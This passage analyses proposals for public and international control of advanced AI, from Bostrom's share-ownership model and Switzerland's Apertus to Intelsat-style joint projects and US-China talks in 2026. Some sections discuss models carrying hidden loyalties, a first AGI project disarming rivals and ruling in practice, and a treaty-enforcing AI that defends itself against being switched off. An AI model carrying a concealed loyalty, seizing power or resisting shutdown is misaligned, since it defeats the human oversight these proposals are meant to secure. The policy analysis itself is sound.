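Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of superintelligence, proposes almost the reverse of nationalization. In his "open global investment" model, private companies develop AGI, and people and governments all over the world can buy their shares. The country where a company is based writes safety rules for it and can stop it from releasing a dangerous product. But that country also makes seizing the company as hard as it can and promises not to impose confiscatory taxes, a promise Sanders's bill would break.

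A company could separate income from votes by issuing shares with different voting rights. In Bostrom's illustration, Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B ten and Class C a thousand. Everyone could buy Class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy Class B or C. With these numbers, votes would not be spread very widely, since the owner of 1,000 Class C shares would have as many votes as the owners of a million Class A shares.

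The model is meant to give powerful people a reason to leave the company alone. A foreign minister whose country owns part of an American AGI company stands to lose money if sabotage delays it, and American investors would resist a president who tried to take it over. Bostrom also thinks ordinary property law is more reliable than a new institution and could be ready much sooner. He accepts that rivals such as China would still build their own systems, though perhaps with less urgency.

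Bostrom estimates that global share ownership is slightly less unequal than ownership of an American national project would be. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people, so a national project would exclude the other 95.8%. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If 4.2% of people share an asset equally and nobody else has any, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. His estimate for global share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92.

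The comparison favours Bostrom's model less than it seems to, because both figures are extremely high and different people would hold the influence in each case. A cleaner in Ohio would have the same vote as a billionaire in electing the government that ran a national project, but might own no shares in a private one. Bostrom replies that charities, pension funds and governments could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and that taxes would spread some of the profits. Both would help with income, but influence would still depend mostly on money, and fund managers would hold much of that influence. According to figures he cites, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies.

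Foreign shareholders would also have less control than their share of the votes. An investor in Norway with a fifth of Anthropic's shares could have done nothing about the June 2026 order that cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5. Bostrom discusses a technical defence in which several countries hold cryptographic keys to the company's data centres. With nine countries, for example, the machines might need regular signals from at least four to keep running, so any six could shut them down by withholding theirs if the United States broke its promises. An American president who believed that AGI would decide wars would be very unlikely to agree to this.

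The model works best as an argument against assuming that state ownership is the more democratic choice. It is weaker as a plan for public control, because it depends heavily on the host government's rules, which Bostrom does not specify in detail. He also concedes that if AI advances very quickly, rule-making will be too slow, and officials may have to work inside the company or share in managing it. The model would then begin to resemble soft nationalization with a wider group of investors.

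### Public AI and Switzerland's Apertus

A government can provide a public AI model without owning any part of OpenAI. Public AI means models or computing capacity that public bodies build, own or run for public use. For instance, a 2025 California law set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

Apertus is one of the most complete examples. Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. Around 40% of the text was not in English. Anyone can download the weights and use them commercially. The developers also published the training code and documented the data closely enough for others to reconstruct it, which companies that release weights rarely do. They left out text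 from websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to collect it, even when it had been collected before the owner objected.

The larger version has 70 billion parameters (individual weights). A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train such a model at

6 × parameters × tokens,

which comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Apertus. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released two months earlier, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or roughly 80 times as much. Apertus performed about as well as models that Meta had given away in 2024. By late 2026 it was a long way behind both the frontier and the best free models.

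A public model that trails commercial ones can still help a public body negotiate a lower price. Suppose a commercial model is worth 10 million francs a year to a Swiss canton, while a free public model is worth 7 million but costs 2 million to run, for a net benefit of 5 million. The company can't charge more than 5 million, because above that price the canton would do better with the public model. If the public model falls so far behind that it is worth only 3 million, the company can charge up to 9 million. The public model's bargaining value shrinks gradually as it falls behind, and disappears only when running it costs as much as it is worth to the canton.

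A canton could strengthen its position more cheaply by downloading a better Chinese or American model, and for many tasks that would be sensible. But even with the weights, it wouldn't know what the developers trained the model on, so a hidden bias or secret loyalty would be harder to find. A country that trains its own model also keeps people who know how to train one, and they can help judge the products companies try to sell.

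Public AI does much less to give the public control of frontier models. Switzerland can't use Apertus to influence when OpenAI releases a model, or to defend a power grid against attacks planned by a far more capable model. Publishing the weights also gives up some control, because the developers can't take them back. For a modest model, openness is worth that small loss. A public laboratory that reached the frontier would have to choose between publishing its weights and keeping the power to withhold a dangerous model.

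Public ownership also doesn't mean the public decides how a model behaves. The researchers who built Apertus wrote a charter, based on Swiss constitutional values, to guide its answers to controversial questions. Swiss voters did not vote on the charter, although Switzerland decides many issues by referendum.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to help write the principles for a model. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region, took part in the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI. It worked as follows:

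1. The researchers put a few example statements about how a chatbot should behave on Polis, a website for collecting opinions.
2. Participants voted to agree, disagree or pass on statements, and added their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, and kept those with broad support across different groups of opinion.
4. They rewrote these as principles, such as preferring the answer that gives balanced and objective information.
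5. They trained one small model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, then compared them.

The method for choosing statements gives minorities more influence than a simple vote. Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike. It then scores each statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agree with it, with a small correction for groups that have cast few votes. Suppose 800 people form one group and 200 form another. If 90% of the first group and 40% of the second agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, although 80% of all participants support it. A statement with 65% support in both groups scores 0.42 and ranks higher. This is a reasonable way to look for common ground, but it leaves out questions on which people are deeply divided, and Anthropic's researchers chose the rule.

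About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. The models trained on the two sets of principles did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, with the clearest gains on disability and physical appearance.

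The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but it gave participants limited power. Anthropic did not switch its product to the public's principles, though it later added one from the experiment, about disability rights, to the principles for its Claude 3 models. Participants had no vote on that choice or when Anthropic later revised its constitution. The screening also left out people with little familiarity with AI, though it affects them as much as anyone.

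### OpenAI's consultations

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In August 2025 it published a more direct exercise, in which more than 1,000 people from around the world read requests that raised disputed questions of value, ranked several possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these rankings with how the answers would rank under its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave.

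The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI proposed changes to the document, then accepted some, postponed others and rejected a few. Publishing the rejections was useful because it let outsiders see where the company had overruled people. But the public commented on answers to questions OpenAI had picked, and OpenAI decided what the comments meant for its rules. Changes to the document also matter only if training makes the models follow them, which the participants had no way to check.

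Meta held a somewhat different forum with Stanford University in 2023. In small online groups, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots and questioned experts, and they answered a survey before and after. Discussion gives people a chance to change their minds, which a ranking exercise mostly doesn't. Meta was also free to ignore the results.

A company can learn a good deal from citizen panels about what its customers will accept. But it has little reason to make a panel's votes binding, because the panel might forbid something profitable or order the company to delay a model while a competitor goes ahead. Binding power would probably have to come from a law or from a joint commitment by many companies.

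### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to reflect the population, who hear evidence, debate a question and make recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024. Its 60 members met over three weekends and presented their views to the prime minister. They advised on the European Union's approach to AI and had no power over any company's model.

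Citizens' assemblies sometimes lead to large changes, usually because someone with formal authority has agreed beforehand to take them seriously. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion. A majority recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, at least in early pregnancy, an option that politicians had avoided. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals, and the final decision went to a referendum in 2018, in which 66.4% voted to remove the ban.

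A government may not keep its promises to a citizen panel. In France, President Macron told the 150 members of a citizens' climate convention that he would pass their proposals on "without filter". He rejected three of their 149 proposals as soon as they reported in 2020, and the government and parliament weakened many of the others. The members later rated the government's handling of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

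An assembly would be better at setting lasting rules for AI than at judging individual launches. The Irish citizens spent five weekends over about five months on abortion, while AI companies release new models every few weeks. Citizens could reasonably settle whether a public chatbot should try to talk someone out of a legal but risky choice, or when an AI system must tell the police about a user. They would be less useful for deciding whether a particular model is too good at hacking, because that depends on classified tests and quick technical judgement.

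Whoever runs a citizen panel can steer it by choosing the question and the experts. An AI company that funded a panel on its own products would have reason to ask how polite its models should be, but not whether it should build the next one at all. A parliament could choose the question instead, and require the company to adopt the panel's recommendations or publish its reasons for refusing within, say, 60 days. The company would still have the final say unless the law also let a regulator overrule a poorly justified refusal.

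A public fund could give a citizens' panel stronger powers. Bostrom suggests that institutions holding shares for people too poor to buy them could decide democratically how to vote. A law like Sanders's could likewise let a citizens' panel, rather than seven presidential nominees, decide how the fund votes on the most important questions. A president would find it harder to control 100 people chosen by lottery who serve for a few months. If the panel controlled 5% of the votes, the other owners could outvote it, but with 50% it could block a merger or refuse to re-elect a director. Its members would still depend on the company to tell them what its models can do.

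## Would states hand control of AI to an international body?

A public fund or citizens' panel in one country has no authority over the models another country builds. Some writers therefore want governments to share control of the most powerful AI, through a joint project or an international inspection agency.

States sometimes give each other control over important things. In 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbours agreed to put coal and steel, which they had needed to arm against each other, under a common High Authority. Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check. But no country with a commanding lead in a decisive weapon has ever handed it to an international body; the United States came closest to doing so, in 1946.

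### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American offer to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, license the rest and search every country for secret plants. Once this system was running, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the roughly nine it had, and share what it knew. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

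Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out how to check compliance.

Each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. Under the American order of steps, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. It would also have lost its veto in a body where America's friends had a majority. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could tell whether Stalin was building a bomb, which he was.

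The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949. Better terms might not have helped, since Stalin wanted his own bomb, and the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific during the talks.

### Intelsat

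The United States was more willing to share communications satellites. In 1964 it set up Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The organisation owned and ran a global satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system. This gave the United States 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

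For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

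America's partners accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40%. The United States had expected to lose influence later, and in return it got a quick deal and control over early choices, including the type of satellite.

The United States could have built the system alone. But it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. The Europeans thought about threatening to build a rival system, then realised they lacked the technology.

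Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will share a valuable technology with allies if it keeps most of the control. It is much weaker evidence about sharing with enemies, since the Soviet Union never joined during these years and launched its own, much smaller system in 1971. Armed forces also kept separate satellites for their secrets. Separating military from civilian use would be harder with AGI, because the same model could run both a call centre and a cyberattack.

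### The first AGI project as a world government

*AGI and World Government*, a note that Forethought calls work in progress, gives a reason to want other countries involved. If alignment works, whoever runs the first AGI project chooses its systems' goals. If those systems improve themselves very quickly, the project could gain enough economic and military power to disarm its rivals and stop anyone else from building a competitor. It would then be an unelected world government in practice.

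Unlike a private company, an AI project run by the American government would have no higher authority that could stop it. Other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply essential parts for making chips, unless they got a copy of the model weights.

These threats would work less well against a coalition. It would have more military power than any one member, and could include every country that the chip industry depends on. It would also leave fewer hostile countries outside, making an attack less likely. But the countries still excluded might be more desperate. Forethought warns that they could steal model weights, neglect safety to catch up, or strike data centres. It proposes offering them a share of the benefits and promises to respect their sovereignty.

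The main advantage of a coalition is that its members can restrain each other. Forethought illustrates this with a rough calculation. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into a dictatorship, and four leaders would have to agree, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are unrelated. But a war or a political movement could bring several authoritarian leaders to power together, and one powerful leader could put pressure on the rest.

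The argument depends on AI progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one place. If competitors are only months behind and progress is gradual, the first project would probably just be the first of several.

### A joint project or an inspection agency

A joint project would put the strongest models under shared ownership, while an inspection agency would leave them with companies or governments and check what those owners did. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an unusually detailed plan for a joint project, based on Intelsat and founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Arguments for an inspection agency usually start from the IAEA. According to The Cairo Review, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested the IAEA as a model for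 a body that could include China.

| | Joint project, as Forethought designs it | Inspection agency, on the IAEA model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Nine founders, each with part of an encrypted copy | The companies or governments that trained the model |
| Who votes | Countries, in proportion to their investment | A board of member states |
| How it would catch cheats | Oversight of large training runs outside the project | Chip records, visits to data centres and developers' reports |

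In Forethought's plan, the United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders would share 15%. Countries that follow the rules would receive 10%, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. The shares would not change with population, because a country with AGI might be able to create huge numbers of digital citizens.

With 52%, the United States could take most decisions alone. Major ones, such as what the AI should aim at or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' agreement is essential because the United States could otherwise make even major decisions alone in some cases. Companies would have no votes, so if they bought the whole 23% and those shares did not count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. But the draft treaty attached to the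 plan mentions only the two-thirds vote.

Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, and each founder's leaders could shut down the project's data centres. These safeguards would have to work even if the United States tried to seize the half of the computers on its soil. Ordinary computers have to decrypt a model to run it, so the protection would depend on special chips that hide the weights even from the people who control the building.

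China would not be a founder but could join later. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this more likely. To Beijing, the offer might look much like Baruch's. China would have to stop training frontier models now in return for later benefits from a body that the United States and its allies control.

More countries might accept an inspection agency because they would give up less control, but the agency would also be able to do less. The IAEA can report violations but relies on governments to punish them, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto UN sanctions. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

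### Finding a secret training run

Forethought's treaty would forbid countries to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Inspectors could probably find a project of that size today. If one of Nvidia's H100 chips does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run lasting 100 days needs

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 290,000 chips.

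At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use about 400 megawatts, as much as a small city.

But suppose training methods become three times as efficient every year. Training the same model would take about 32,000 chips after two years and about 3,600 after four. Those 3,600 chips would use around five megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary data centre. The agency would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more innocent businesses under inspection. Newer chips make the problem worse because they do more work per watt.

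Records of who buys advanced chips would help reveal violations, because few factories can make the chips. Staff who report violations would also help. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and outsiders learned the programme's true scale only when scientists defected.

### Letting AI enforce the treaty

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss a different solution in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), in which countries jointly build an AI system to uphold their agreement and give the system the means to enforce it. A human institution's aims can change as its staff retire, but the AI system's aims would not have to. It could also keep many copies of its instructions to detect tampering.

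Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the size of their training runs and jointly build a system that reads the records of every large data centre in both countries. The system reports to each government only whether the other has broken the limit. A human inspector who visited a secret military site would leave knowing some of the host country's secrets, but the system could erase everything except its answer. It could also cut off a violator's chips automatically, which would achieve Baruch's aim of punishment that no state could veto.

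Each country would first have to make sure the other had not built a secret loyalty into the system. For example, an American engineer might have trained it to overlook a site in Nevada. Both sides would need to inspect the training data and code, test the finished model, and check that the version in use was the one they had tested. The last check is fairly easy, because they can compare a short mathematical fingerprint of the model's weights. But no one can yet reliably find a well-hidden loyalty. As in the delegation model, not knowing the system's bias could be enough reason for a country to refuse. Each country would also have to trust the sensors and records the system relied on.

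States would truly hand over control, and would do so deliberately, because a country that could take it back could also escape the treaty. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution could last for millions of years if the world's main powers set it up and let it defend itself. That would be a disaster if the treaty contained a serious mistake. The founders could include an expiry date or a way to switch the system off if they all agreed, but they would need to decide this before starting it.

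### The diplomacy of 2026

Governments discussed much smaller steps in 2026. American and Chinese officials considered a dialogue on frontier AI around the presidents' summit in Beijing in May, mainly because of Anthropic's Mythos model. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first talks took place in September, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

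Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold further talks and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House, which called this a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and the Chinese text, which said "AI". Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the talks aren't necessarily limited to systems far more capable than people.

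A warning channel is useful only if both sides agree on what to report. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the countries first needed a shared definition of a major risk. They would then have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a country that does not report one. Two days before the presidents met again in November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

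At that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just beforehand. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to approving a list of a thousand targets.

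On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" under which humans would always keep control of AI. Britain will seek agreement on it during its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can notice problems and step in.
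- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

On the first of these, Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in today's techniques for keeping AI safe, and said nobody has reliably shown that these techniques would hold up on stronger models (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). The guardrails would not require any state to share model weights or accept a majority vote. They also seem incompatible with a treaty-enforcing AI that its founders could not switch off.

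Even this may be hard to agree on. In September a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reports that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Britain could still get a statement of principles, or an agreement among a smaller group of willing countries.

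### What would make a state agree

A state has to compare a share of a joint project with its chance of winning alone. Suppose it means to keep its promises, and that a country which loses the race gets nothing. It gains from an agreement if

(1 − q)·(1 − a)·s > (1 − r)·p,

where s is its share of the gains, p is its chance of winning the race, and q is the chance that its partner secretly cheats and takes everything. The chance of a disaster that ruins the prize for everyone is a with an agreement and r without one.

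Giving the leading state a larger share of the gains can make a deal possible, as it did in Intelsat. In an example with invented numbers, the United States has a 70% chance of winning an AI race and China has a 30% chance. The chance of disaster is 20% in a race and 5% under an agreement, and each side thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will cheat. If all the gains are worth 1, racing is worth 0.56 to the United States and 0.24 to China. With 52% of the gains, the agreement would be worth only 0.44 to the United States, so it would refuse. With 66%, it would get slightly more than 0.56, and China's 34% would be worth 0.29, so both would accept.

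If the chance of cheating rises to 20%, no way of dividing the gains satisfies both countries. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and China thinks it has 40%, they can't agree even if cheating is impossible.

Allies could make the United States less confident. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and could threaten to withhold the machines unless it gets a say, although Washington could retaliate. Forethought expects such threats to become more believable if leaders think AGI is close. But that belief could also persuade the leading country that it only needs to stay ahead for a few more months. A serious accident would probably make an agreement more attractive to everyone, because it would raise their estimate of r.

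The formula treats cheating as fatal, which is roughly true when a country agrees to stop building frontier models and its rival secretly continues. A warning channel is much safer to join, since a false report leaves a country not much worse off than no report. This may be why the United States and China could agree to set one up within months, while neither has offered to put its model weights under international control.
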